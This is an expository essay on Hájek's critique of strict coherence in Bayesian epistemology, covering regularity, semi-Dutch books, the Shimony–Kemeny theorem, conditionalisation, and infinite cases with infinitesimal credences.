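# Hájek's "Is Strict Coherence Coherent?": Regularity and Events of Probability Zero

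## Strict coherence and the bet that can lose but cannot win

Bayesians represent an agent's beliefs by numerical degrees of confidence, and they hold that these numbers must obey the axioms of probability, a condition they call coherence. Some of them also require regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives every possibility a probability above zero. Coherence and regularity together make up strict coherence. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2012) argues that strict coherence is untenable. He considers a logical and a metaphysical version of regularity, which differ in what they count as possible, and tries to rebut each defence of regularity. He then argues directly that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action, so that norms of belief and of action that seem plausible are inconsistent.

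One of those defences is an argument about bets that Abner Shimony published in 1955 and John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap developed further. It adapts the Dutch book argument, the most famous Bayesian justification for coherence itself.

### Credences, prices and Dutch books

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Betting arguments turn this number into a price. According to Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence p in X if and only if a bet that pays S if X is true and nothing otherwise is worth p times S to the agent. With credence ½ in heads, a $1 bet on heads is worth 50 cents. The agent will buy or sell the bet at that price. Selling it means collecting 50 cents now and paying $1 if the coin lands heads. These arguments assume an ideal agent who makes no logical mistakes and, for simplicity, values each extra dollar as much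 as the last.

The probability axioms put three conditions on a credence function cr:

1. Non-negativity: cr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
2. Normalisation: cr(T) = 1 for every tautology T.
3. Finite additivity: cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at the agent's own prices, that together lose money in every possible outcome. According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose credences violate one of the three probability axioms is open to such a set. Suppose an agent violates additivity by having credence 0.3 that Ajax will win a race, 0.4 that Bella will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. Only one horse can win, so the last credence should be 0.7. The agent will buy a $1 bet on Ajax for 30 cents and a $1 bet on Bella for 40 cents, and will sell a $1 bet on "Ajax or Bella" for 60 cents. The agent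 is then 10 cents down before the race, and the result can't change that. If either horse wins, the agent collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another, and if neither wins, no more money changes hands. If the agent's last credence were 0.8 instead of 0.6, a bookmaker could take 10 cents by reversing all three bets.

The Dutch book theorem gives agents a reason to be coherent only if coherent agents can avoid Dutch books. Hájek illustrates this by noting that everyone who violates a given principle will eventually die, which is no reason to obey it, since those who obey it will die too. In 1955, Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that no Dutch book exists against coherent prices. They allowed only finitely many bets, a restriction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats as essential to stating the result correctly.

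### Shimony's argument

A coherent agent can still accept a bet that can lose but cannot win. Suppose an agent is about to see an ordinary die rolled and has credence 1/5 in each of the numbers one to five and credence 0 in six. These credences obey all three probability axioms, so no finite set of bets at the agent's prices is sure to lose. But the agent prices a bet that pays $1 on six at nothing, and will therefore give one away.

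Shimony's argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Suppose that A is possible and that the agent has credence 0 in A.
2. Credences fix betting prices, so the agent's price for a bet that pays $1 if A is true is $0. The agent will sell the bet for that price.
3. If A is false, the agent has received nothing and pays nothing. If A is true, the agent has received nothing and pays $1.
4. Since A is possible, there is at least one possible outcome in which the agent loses, and there is none in which the agent gains.
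5. Rational credences do not leave an agent open to a transaction of this kind.
6. So a rational agent does not have credence 0 in anything possible.

The size of the stake makes no difference, because the price of a million-dollar bet on A is also zero. An agent with credence 1 in a proposition that might be false will also accept a bet that can lose but cannot win, since they will pay a dollar for a bet that returns at most a dollar.

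Shimony worked with conditional credences, which correspond to bets that are called off, and their price refunded, if some condition fails. Regularity then requires that an agent have credence 1 in h given e only if e logically implies h. An agent who violates this requirement will pay $1 for a conditional bet that returns $1 if h and e are both true. The agent gets the dollar back if e is false, and loses it if e is true and h is false. The simpler version about A is the special case in which e is a logical truth.

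Such an arrangement is usually called a semi-Dutch book, a set of acceptable bets that loses in at least one possible outcome and gains in none. Hacking (1968), in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*, quotes Shimony's description of a bettor who "can at best lose nothing" and will lose in at least one possible outcome.

An agent who refuses all bets has a net gain of zero whatever happens. Refusing is therefore better than accepting a Dutch book in every possible outcome, so decision theorists call accepting it strictly dominated. Refusing a semi-Dutch book is better in some outcomes and equally good in the rest, so accepting it is only weakly dominated. Step 5 relies on weak dominance, which is the less serious fault. Hájek replies that an agent who is certain that A is false can consistently admit that the loss is possible and not be troubled by it.

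In one respect, Shimony's argument from credence 0 requires less than the Dutch book argument for additivity. The race example needed three bets, and it works only if an agent who accepts each bet singly must also accept them as a package. Several philosophers reject that assumption. Shimony's argument needs only one bet, so their objection does not apply to it.

### Equal credences in X and in "X and Y"

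The same reasoning can count against an agent who doesn't give credence 0 to anything. In *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines someone who has credences in only two propositions, X, that it will be rainy tomorrow, and "X and Y", that it will be rainy and hot. Both credences are ½. The agent has no credence at all in "X and not Y", rain without heat. But additivity requires the credence in X to equal the sum of the credences in "X and Y" and "X and not Y", so the only credence in "X and not Y" that the agent could coherently add is 0.

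At these prices the agent will sell a £10 bet on X for £5 and buy a £10 bet on "X and Y" for £5. The two prices cancel, so the agent's net payoff depends on the weather.

| Tomorrow | Bet on X (sold) | Bet on "X and Y" (bought) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and hot | pays out £10 | collects £10 | £0 |
| Rainy, not hot | pays out £10 | collects nothing | −£10 |
| Not rainy | pays out nothing | collects nothing | £0 |

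Pettigrew calls a set of bets that can lose but cannot win an almost-Dutch book, and uses the idea to state regularity more fully. On this version, an agent's credences must be extendable to a regular probability function over all the propositions that can be built from those the agent has considered. Pettigrew shows that if no such extension exists, some set of stakes on the agent's actual credences will produce an almost-Dutch book.

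The idea of the proof is geometrical, and a graph of the weather example shows it. One axis is the credence in X and the other is the credence in "X and Y". Each row of the table gives a corner, with 1 for true and 0 for false: (1, 1) for rain and heat, (1, 0) for rain without heat, and (0, 0) for no rain. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting account of coherence in the 1930s, observed that the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the corners, which here fill a triangle. A regular agent gives some weight to all three corners, so the agent's credences lie strictly inside the triangle. The credences (½, ½) lie on the edge between (0, 0) and (1, 1), with no weight on (1, 0). The stakes, −10 on X and +10 on "X and Y", form a direction at right angles to that edge. The bets break even at both ends of the edge and lose at (1, 0). In *Three characterizations of strict coherence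 on infinite-valued events*, Flaminio proves a matching result for events that can be true to a degree: the prices that are safe from semi-Dutch books are the interior points of the region of coherent prices.

### Kemeny's converse

Shimony's argument needs a converse for the same reason that the Dutch book argument does. If regular agents were also open to semi-Dutch books, irregular ones would have no special reason to change. Kemeny (1955) proved the converse in *Fair Bets and Inductive Probabilities*. He showed that adding regularity, an axiom he called "highly controversial", to the usual axioms is exactly what is needed to satisfy Shimony's stricter criterion of fairness as well as de Finetti's weaker one.

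A short proof goes through expected gain, the sum of an agent's possible gains, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. Take a bet on A with stake S, where S is positive if the agent buys the bet and negative if the agent sells it. At the agent's own price the net gain is S(1 − cr(A)) if A is true and −S·cr(A) if A is false. The expected gain is therefore

cr(A) · S(1 − cr(A)) − (1 − cr(A)) · S·cr(A) = 0.

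Every bet at the agent's own price is fair in this sense, because its expected gain is 0. If the agent's credences are coherent, the expected gain of a finite package of bets is the sum of the expected gains of its members, so it is also 0.

Now work out the same quantity outcome by outcome. Finitely many bets sort the possible outcomes into finitely many groups, according to which bets win, and within a group the package always yields the same net gain. Write G₁, …, Gₘ for these gains and c₁, …, cₘ for the agent's credences in the groups. Then

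c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … + cₘGₘ = 0.

Suppose that the package is a semi-Dutch book. Then no gain is positive, and at least one is negative. Each group contains at least one possible outcome, so for a regular agent every c is above 0. The sum on the left therefore has at least one negative term and no positive terms, so it is negative. But it has to equal 0, so a regular agent is not open to any semi-Dutch book with finitely many bets.

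The converse theorem for ordinary Dutch books follows from the same equation. If every G is negative, the weighted sum is negative for any coherent agent, regular or not, because the weights add up to 1 and cannot all be 0. Regularity matters only when some outcomes bring no loss. For the agent who gives away a $1 bet on six, the equation is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0, which involves no contradiction because the losing outcome has weight 0.

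Even a slight increase in the agent's credence in six adds some prospect of gain to the risk of loss. At a credence of 0.01, the agent charges a cent for the $1 bet, and so loses 99 cents if the die shows six and gains a cent otherwise. The agent still considers the bet fair.

### Carnap's equivalence and the two uses of the name

Carnap had his own reason for requiring regularity, which was to avoid excluding any logical possibility in advance. His *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) dealt with the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, starting from a probability measure that precedes all evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, he required that measure to give a positive number to every state-description, a complete account of which individuals have which properties. A language with one predicate and four names has 16 state-descriptions,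 and a regular measure gives each of them a positive share of the total probability of 1.

By 1971 Carnap had put the two results together. According to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Carnap took Shimony to have shown that only regular credences are immune to semi-Dutch books, and Kemeny to have shown that all regular credences are. Regularity and immunity would then be equivalent for any agent who obeys the probability axioms.

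Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018), in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, point out that this equivalence, the Shimony–Kemeny theorem, covers only finitely many events and an agent with a price for every one of them. De Finetti's theorem about ordinary coherence lets the agent leave some events unpriced and does not limit the underlying language in this way. They remove part of the restriction by showing, in a result close to Pettigrew's, that prices for a finite set of events are immune exactly when they extend to a regular probability function. Infinity raises a different kind of difficulty, because no real-valued probability function can be regular when the sample space (the set of all outcomes to which the function applies) is uncountable.

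Hacking records that Shimony called his condition "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness" before "strict coherence" became common. That term now has two uses. For Tang, as for Flaminio and colleagues, credences are strictly coherent when they are immune to semi-Dutch books. For Hájek, they are strictly coherent when they are coherent and regular, a condition that makes no reference to betting. The Shimony–Kemeny theorem shows that the same credences meet both definitions in the finite setting. But this equivalence has to be proved, and a philosopher may accept regularity for reasons unrelated to betting.

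## The defences of regularity and Hájek's replies

What regularity requires depends on the meaning of "possible", and its defenders have meant different things by the word. Hájek's 2012 paper includes logical and metaphysical versions. His slides for a talk, *Staying Regular?*, add a doxastic version, which concerns what is compatible with the agent's own beliefs.

### What counts as possible

Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap meant logical possibility, so on their version an agent may give credence 0 only to contradictions. Hájek thinks an agent may also rationally give credence 0 to "Clinton is the number 17". This is not a contradiction in form, but anyone who understands it can tell without investigation that it is false. The probability axioms are not truths of logic, so logical regularity would also require an agent to give some credence to their being false. A defender can avoid the Clinton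 example by counting everything knowable without experience as a logical truth, including mathematics and "All bachelors are unmarried". Tang calls the resulting broad notion a priori possibility.

The philosopher David Lewis chose metaphysical possibility, which covers the ways things could really have been. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, he allows credence 0 only for "the empty proposition, true at no worlds". Clinton could not have been a number, so Lewis's version permits credence 0 that he is one. But it seems too lenient in other cases. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although chemists had to discover this. If so, Lewis's version allows an agent to be certain that water is H₂O before doing any chemistry.

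In other cases, metaphysical regularity seems too strict. There could have been no thinking things, so it requires an agent to give that possibility positive credence. Hájek finds this closer to irrational than to rationally required, and mentions a Dutch book argument against it. In a simple reconstruction, an agent with credence 0.01 that no thinking thing exists will pay a cent for a bet that pays $1 if none does. But any buyer is a thinking thing, and so always loses the cent.

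Whatever sense of "possible" defenders of the betting argument choose for regularity must also apply to the Dutch book argument for coherence. Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* uses the same set of possible worlds for both. If those are the metaphysically possible worlds, anyone who is less than certain that water is H₂O is open to a sure loss, because they would pay for a bet against it that cannot win. Hájek does not think this loss makes the agent irrational, since the agent may have good reason to be uncertain.

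Doxastic regularity avoids these examples. An agent who believes that thinking things exist, or that Clinton is not a number, may have credence 1 in that proposition. Hájek considers this the most plausible version of regularity, though he thinks it is also false. It is weaker than epistemic regularity, which concerns what the agent's knowledge leaves open. People believe everything they know and more, so their beliefs leave fewer possibilities open than their knowledge does. Therefore, if doxastic regularity fails, epistemic regularity fails too.

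The doxastic version of regularity may be trivial. Tang notes that if credence 1 in a proposition is enough for believing it, an agent can satisfy doxastic regularity simply by raising their credence in the proposition to 1. For example, an agent who raises their credence to 1 that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE then believes that there was no collision. A collision is no longer compatible with what they believe, so the rule no longer requires them to give it positive credence. The principle has content only if an agent can have credence 0 in something and still regard it as a live possibility. Hájek thinks this can happen when someone throws a dart at random at a continuous line, since each point on the line has probability 0.

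### Incontrovertible evidence

One defence of regularity starts from the premise that credences should match the strength of the evidence. Credence 1 is the highest possible, so it should require evidence that nothing could overturn. On this view, nobody has such evidence for a proposition that might be false, so nobody should give such a proposition credence 1.

Tang attributes two counterexamples to Hájek's 2012 paper. An agent's own existence is neither logically nor metaphysically necessary, yet it seems permissible for the agent to have credence 1 in it, and a lower credence may even be irrational. A rational and omniscient being would also have credence 1 in countless propositions that could have been false. One might object that knowledge doesn't require credence 1, so even a being who knew every truth could have regular credences. Tang answers that we can imagine a being who knows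 every truth for certain. He adds that an ordinary person having an experience of blackness can arguably be certain of having it.

These examples show that the defence conflates whether a proposition could have been false with how strong the evidence for it is. The strength of the evidence depends on who is assessing the proposition and from where, but whether it could have been false does not. The defence still counts against credence 1 in the asteroid proposition, since no human has incontrovertible evidence for it. But it supports only a rule against certainty about most contingent matters, which is weaker than either logical or metaphysical regularity.

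### Open-mindedness and the ratio formula

Lewis defends regularity as a form of open-mindedness. An agent who starts with irregular credences and learns by conditionalisation, he argues, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Conditionalisation is the rule that, on learning E, an agent's new credence in X should equal their old credence in X given E. Bayesians usually define that conditional credence by the ratio formula:

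cr(X | E) = cr(X and E) / cr(E), provided that cr(E) > 0.

Suppose cr(X) = 0. "X and E" cannot be more probable than X, so cr(X and E) is also 0, and so is the ratio cr(X and E)/cr(E). This holds for every E with positive credence, so no such evidence will raise the agent's credence in X.

The difference between 0 and a very small number is therefore large. Imagine that one agent has credence 0 that a die has landed six and another has credence 0.001. A witness reports a six. The second agent thinks such a report has probability 0.99 if the die shows six and 0.001 if it doesn't. After the report, this agent's credence in six is

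(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5.

A second independent and equally reliable witness raises the other agent's credence to about 0.999. The first agent's credence is still 0 after a thousand witnesses. If the first agent also had credence 0 in the report, the ratio would be 0/0 and conditionalisation would not determine a new credence.

Hájek locates the fault in the formula. As Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues, the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. The probability of a six given a six is plainly 1, even for someone whose credence in six is 0. He recommends taking conditional probability as primitive, in the manner of Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, and deriving unconditional probability from it. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, states the rules for one version, in which any possible proposition can serve as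 the condition:

1. For every possible G, the credences given G obey the probability axioms.
2. cr(G | G) = 1 for every possible G.
3. cr(E | G) = cr(E | F) × cr(F | G), whenever E entails F, F entails G, and F is possible.

The unconditional credence in E is then the credence in E given a tautology. Under these rules an agent can have credence 0 in six and credence 1 in six given six, because Rule 3 requires only that 0 = 1 × 0. An agent who sees the six can go from 0 to 1 by conditionalisation, so Lewis's "no matter what the evidence" does not apply to them.

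This answers only part of the objection. When E has positive credence, rule 3 reduces to the ratio formula, so the agent who had credence 0 in six and positive credence in the witness's report still ignores the report. Only learning something that also had credence 0, such as the six itself, can change this agent's mind. A defender of open-mindedness can fairly complain that ordinary testimony remains useless.

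Earman's further complaint concerns what happens after the first update. Suppose an agent learns that the die landed on an even number and later discovers that it landed on five. After the first update, the agent has no credences conditional on five, because five is incompatible with what the agent had learned. The agent needs a new set of conditional credences, and many sets will fit. Earman regards the advice to choose one of them as empty, because the agent needs to know which one to choose.

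Another of the drawbacks of irregularity that Hájek lists is that some live possibilities get credence 0, the same as contradictions. Primitive conditional credences offer a way to tell them apart, because a possible proposition has credence 1 given itself and a contradiction cannot serve as a condition. Finer comparisons are harder. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to several proposals, including one of Hájek's, for ranking events using conditional credences. These proposals correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but get other comparisons wrong. Pruss (2025) argues for a more general limit, stated in the title *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*. So primitive conditional credences work for some updates but don't capture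 everything that regularity was meant to secure.

### A risk taken for nothing

The betting argument has a different basis. Many philosophers read a Dutch book as a sign that the agent has valued one thing in two ways, rather than as a literal loss of money. In the earlier horse race, for instance, the agent priced separate bets on Ajax and Bella together higher than a single bet on "Ajax or Bella", although the prospect is the same. But an agent with credence 0 in six has only one price for a bet on six, which is nothing.

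Hájek therefore denies that a semi-Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, even by analogy, since the agent admits that a loss is possible but is "100% confident" that it won't occur. An omniscient God would accept such bets too, and would be no worse for it. Earman agrees, because a Dutch-bookable agent finds each bet in a set acceptable but prefers not to accept the set, whereas an irregular agent's preferences contain no such conflict. He adds that arguments from scoring rules, which grade credences without using bets, support coherence but not strict coherence.

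The defender may answer that an agent who gives away a bet on six is foolish, even if consistent, because she risks a loss and gets nothing in return. One of Hájek's examples seems to count against this. Anyone who goes to Venice might die painfully there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. He uses the example to argue against taking Dutch books too literally, but it also suggests that a bare possibility of loss need not matter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the traveller gets to see Venice in return for the risk.

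The defender's point is strongest when an agent gives an event credence 0 without being certain that it won't happen. Someone who is certain that the die will not land on six has no reason to mind the risk. But someone who has credence 0 that a dart will hit a particular point, and still thinks it might, cannot say that it won't, so Hájek's reply is not available to them.

Even so, the fault may lie in the agent's choice of bets and not in her credences. Pettigrew argues in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* that an irregular agent's credences permit a weakly dominated act, but this assumes that credences fix betting prices. An agent could instead keep credence 0 and refuse to give bets away, because refusing is never worse and might be better. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) takes a similar approach. It agrees with Shimony that an agent should accept a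 gamble that can win and cannot lose, even if its expected value is 0, but it adopts this as a separate principle and does not require regular probabilities. A semi-Dutch book therefore shows at most that an agent should not treat every bet with an expected gain of 0 as acceptable. To establish regularity, its defender must also show that credences alone should settle which bets are acceptable.

### The clash with conditionalisation

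Regularity also conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of learning. An agent who conditionalises on a contingent proposition E has a new credence in E of cr(E and E) / cr(E), which is 1, and a new credence in "not E" of 0. For example, a regular agent starts with credence 1/6 in each face of a die and learns that an even number has come up. The agent now has credence 0 in one, three and five, and so will give away a bet on five, which means accepting a semi-Dutch book.

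This is awkward for Bayesians because they also defend conditionalisation with a Dutch book argument. Earman describes the argument, which Lewis and Paul Teller developed, as a series of bets in two stages. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in F and credence 0.6 in E given F, but would have credence only 0.5 in E after learning F. The agent first pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on E, which the bookmaker will cancel and refund if F is false, and 5 cents for a 10-cent bet on F. If F is false, the agent loses the 5 cents. If F is true, the agent gains 5 cents on the second bet, but then sells a $1 bet on E for 50 cents, having paid 60 cents for the same bet. The net loss is again 5 cents. An agent who adopted credence 0.6 in E on learning F would avoid this second loss.

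According to Hájek's survey, Earman took the clash to reveal a serious internal problem for Bayesianism in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). One betting argument is meant to show that agents should conditionalise, and a closely related one that the resulting credences are irrational. Hájek avoids the problem by denying that the second argument exposes any irrationality.

Lewis avoids the clash by requiring regularity only of initial credences, those an agent would have before getting any evidence. Hájek jokingly calls such agents "Bayesian Superbabies". If the initial credences are regular, an agent who learns E gives zero credence only to propositions incompatible with E, because cr(X and E) was above 0 for every X compatible with E. Earman objects that if the initial credences and the update are rational, the resulting irregular credences must be rational too, so regularity is not a requirement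 on rational credences in general.

Lewis can accept this, because his argument from stubbornness concerns an agent's initial credences. Shimony's argument is harder to restrict in this way, because it doesn't depend on when the agent acquired the credences. An agent who has just conditionalised is as exposed to a semi-Dutch book as one who began with a credence of 0. A defender could exclude the losing outcome by counting only outcomes compatible with the evidence as possible, but that replaces logical or metaphysical regularity with an evidential version, and the betting argument no longer supports the principle that Shimony and Carnap wanted.

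Another defence is to deny that anyone learns anything with certainty. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain learning. Suppose an agent glimpses a die in poor light and raises their credence in "even" from 0.5 to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule keeps the agent's credences given "even" and given "odd" fixed, and averages them with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Each even number gets 0.3 and each odd number about 0.033, so the agent's credences remain regular. Earman welcomes a rule that allows for uncertain learning but finds it self-serving to insist that all learning is uncertain.

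### Tang's reformulation

Tang finds a gap at an earlier point in Shimony's argument. A bet on p loses if p is false. But to conclude that an agent with credence 1 in p might lose such a bet, Shimony must also assume that p could be false while the agent has that credence and makes the bet. This is not always possible. I might not have existed, but then I could not have bet on my existence. An omniscient God cannot bet on a falsehood. So Hájek and Tang disagree about God, who is not open to a semi-Dutch book on Tang's view.

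Someone might object that the laws of logic, narrowly understood, do not exclude God's being wrong about asteroids. Tang replies that a loss possible only in that thin sense has little to do with rationality. He proposes a requirement that fits the cases in which an agent really could lose:

An agent should have credence 1 in p only if p is true in every a priori possibility in which the agent has credence 1 in p.

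The requirement can now allow one agent to have credence 1 in a proposition and forbid another to. An ordinary person may not have credence 1 that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE, because that person could have the credence and be mistaken, but God may. The versions compare as follows for an ordinary agent, assuming that water is necessarily H₂O and that nobody can have credence 1 in their own existence without existing.

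| May the agent have credence 1 that… | Logical (narrow sense) | Metaphysical | Doxastic | Tang's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all bachelors are unmarried | No | Yes | If believed | Yes |
| water is H₂O | No | Yes | If believed | No |
| no asteroid hit Earth in 400 BCE | No | No | If believed | No |
| they themselves exist | No | No | If believed | Yes |
| a random dart will miss a given point | No | No | If believed | No |

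Tang's version keeps much of regularity's appeal, and a corrected form of Shimony's argument supports it better than it supports the original version. But it still conflicts with conditionalisation. Someone who sees a die land on an even number and conditionalises on this has credence 1 in a proposition that they could, a priori, have been mistaken about.

Tang admits he has not solved the case of the dart in the last row. If the dart is infinitely fine and equally likely to land anywhere, credence 1 that it will miss a given point seems reasonable, yet an agent could have that credence and see the dart land there. Tang suggests separating certainty from credence 1 and applying his requirement to certainty alone. The agent could then have credence 1 in a miss without being certain of it. But the usual Bayesian framework has no way to represent that difference, and Tang leaves open whether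 anyone will find one.

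## Infinite cases and the appeal to infinitesimals

The dart problem that Tang leaves unsolved threatens every version of regularity. Suppose someone throws a dart at random at the interval from 0 to 1, so that its probability of landing in any stretch equals the length of the stretch. The point ½ lies inside a stretch of length 1/10, inside one of length 1/100, and so on. The probability of hitting ½ is therefore smaller than every positive real number, and if probabilities are real numbers, it must be 0. The same reasoning applies to every other point in the interval, so the dart is bound to land on a point that had probability 0.

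Hájek develops the example in *Staying Regular?*, and his arguments about infinite cases come mainly from that work and his 2003 paper on conditional probability. The abstract of his 2012 paper describes a direct argument about rational action and does not mention infinite cases.

### Too many outcomes for real-valued credences

The uniform distribution is not to blame. However unevenly an agent spreads real-valued credences over the points, some points will get nothing:

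1. Take any set of mutually exclusive outcomes and any whole number n. If n of the outcomes each had credence above 1/n, their credences would add up to more than 1. So fewer than n of them do.
2. Every positive real number is above 1/n for some n. So every outcome with positive credence is on at least one of these lists: the outcomes above 1/2 (at most one), those above 1/3 (at most two), those above 1/4 (at most three), and so on.
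3. Each list is finite, so one can go through the lists in turn and number every outcome on them. The outcomes with positive credence are therefore countable.
4. The points between 0 and 1 are uncountable. So all but countably many of them have credence 0.

The proof uses only finite additivity. Hájek finds it curious that Andrey Kolmogorov's standard axioms allow a sample space of any size but restrict probabilities to the real numbers.

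Darts with infinitely fine tips do not exist, but scientists face similar cases. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, considers someone who has measured a physical constant and knows only that it lies in a certain range. For any n, this person can divide the range into n intervals that seem equally likely. No exact value can then have a credence above 1/n, although one of the values is correct.

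An agent can give positive credence to each of countably many outcomes. For example, lottery tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can get credences 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. But if the lottery is fair, every ticket must have the same credence. Any positive real number, added to itself enough times, exceeds 1, so the credence must be 0.

Kemeny's theorem still holds in these cases. His proof requires finitely many bets and allows infinitely many outcomes, so regular credences about the dart would protect an agent from every finite semi-Dutch book. But no real-valued credence function over all the points is regular. An agent who considers only a few propositions about the dart can have regular credences, for instance 0.001 that it lands on ½ and 0.999 that it lands elsewhere in the interval, but that agent is not treating the throw as uniform.

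### A sure loss from infinitely many bets

So far, credence 0 in something possible has exposed an agent only to a possible loss. In the fair lottery, it leads to a certain loss if infinitely many bets are allowed. An agent with credence 0 in each ticket's winning will give away, for every ticket, a bet that pays $1 if that ticket wins. One ticket must win, so the agent pays out $1 after receiving nothing.

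An agent who refuses to give bets away is no safer, because at credence 0 any positive price is a good one for the seller. Suppose the agent sells the $1 bet on ticket 1 for 25 cents, the one on ticket 2 for 12.5 cents, the one on ticket 3 for 6.25 cents, and so on. The prices add up to 50 cents, but the agent must pay out $1 whichever ticket wins.

This second scheme fails with the dart. Uncountably many positive prices add up to infinity, for the reason given in the countability proof, so the seller cannot be sure to lose. Easwaran takes this as a principled reason to require countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities, but not to extend the rule to uncountable unions. If agents must also accept bets with an expected gain of exactly 0, this distinction between countable and uncountable unions disappears,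 because someone who gives away a bet on every point will lose $1 too. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, discuss the worry that the reasons for countable additivity also support additivity for unions of any size.

But an infinite Dutch book probably does not reveal any irrationality. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes only finitely many, she may stay in the Garden of Eden. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her, which she would hate. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and does not affect whether she is expelled. So she has a good reason to take each piece and a better reason not to take them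 all, but her preferences contain no contradiction.

The comparison is inexact because the payoffs of bets add up, whereas Eve's punishment depends on how many pieces she takes. But it shows that infinitely many good choices don't necessarily make a good package. The infinite book is more an objection to the fair lottery than to irregularity. An agent with credence 0 in ticket 1 and credences 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in the others is also irregular, but if she sells a bet on every ticket at these prices, she collects exactly $1 and breaks even.

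### Lewis's infinitesimals

Lewis anticipated the objection that "there are too many alternative possible worlds to permit regularity". The objection depends on the assumption that credences are ordinary real numbers, but Lewis thought that many propositions must have infinitesimal credences, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Brian Skyrms made the same proposal.

Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinitesimals make sense. As Easwaran explains, the construction starts with every true statement about the real numbers in a language that can refer to individual numbers but not to sets of them. It then adds a new number c and requires it to be greater than 0 and less than each positive real number. For any finite set of these requirements, some real number is small enough to meet them all. By the compactness theorem of logic, there is then a number system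 that meets all the requirements together. The members of such a system are called hyperreals. They include 2c and c², which are also infinitesimal, and 1/c, which is infinitely large, and they obey the usual rules of arithmetic.

Lewis cited a 1969 paper by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg. They divided the hyperreal interval from 0 to 1 into N segments, where N is an infinitely large whole number, and used the division to give every ordinary point a positive infinitesimal probability. So the fair dart throw has a regular probability function. But Hájek points out that this result covers only a sample space of one particular size, and Lewis himself believed there are more possible worlds than points on a line.

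Infinitesimals help some defences of regularity more than others. They protect an agent from giving away a bet on the point ½, since the bet is now worth slightly more than nothing to the agent. No sum of money is a fair price for it, though, because even a fraction of a cent is too much. Infinitesimals do little for open-mindedness. If the agent's credence in ½ is infinitesimal and a witness's report has an ordinary positive credence, the ratio formula makes the agent's credence in ½ given the report infinitesimal too, so the report moves the agent hardly more than it would someone with credence 0. Easwaran concludes that both agents need evidence that was itself this improbable before they can believe that the dart landed on ½.

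Easwaran also doubts that anyone could have hyperreal credences. His argument assumes that the physical facts determine an agent's credences, that real numbers suffice to describe those facts, and that the function from facts to credences is simple enough that standard set theory can prove it exists without the Axiom of Choice. Without that axiom, standard set theory cannot prove that any function turns real inputs into infinitesimal outputs. So, on these assumptions, no physical agent has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition about darts or coins. The argument makes precise Hájek's earlier complaint that nobody can specify which infinitesimal an event is supposed to have. However, it applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, and someone who regards ideal agents as free of physical limits may not be persuaded. Easwaran replies that ordinary idealisations, such as ignoring friction,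 remove a limitation, whereas this one adds a structure that nothing physical has.

### Williamson's run of heads

In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals fail even in a simple case. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads and is independent of the rest, so x = y/2. But the two runs differ physically only in that one starts a second later, so it seems that x = y. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is 0 in both the real numbers and the hyperreals.

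Defenders of regularity deny that x = y. Ruth Weintraub argues that the two runs differ physically because the later run contains only some of the tosses in the full run. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects Williamson's claim that the events are isomorphic. In a probability model, the first event contains one sequence, all heads, while the second contains two, because the first toss may land either way. Howson concludes that shifting a series of tosses along by one can change its probabilities. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, think that Williamson conflates two models, one that starts counting at the first toss and another that starts at the second.

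Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, answers that Williamson is comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. Parker derives the equality by assuming that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and that an event's chance depends only on the laws and its local circumstances. Events that differ only in when they occur then have equal chances, and rational credences should follow known chances. A defender of regularity must reject one of these assumptions, and Thomas Hofweber rejects the second.

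A related argument uses a single dart thrown at a circle. We mark a point on the circle, then another one radian further round, and continue forever. The marks never coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. We then rotate the set by one radian. Each mark moves to the next, so the new set is the old one without its first point. If the dart is no more likely to land in one direction than another, the two sets are equally probable, so the missing point has probability 0.

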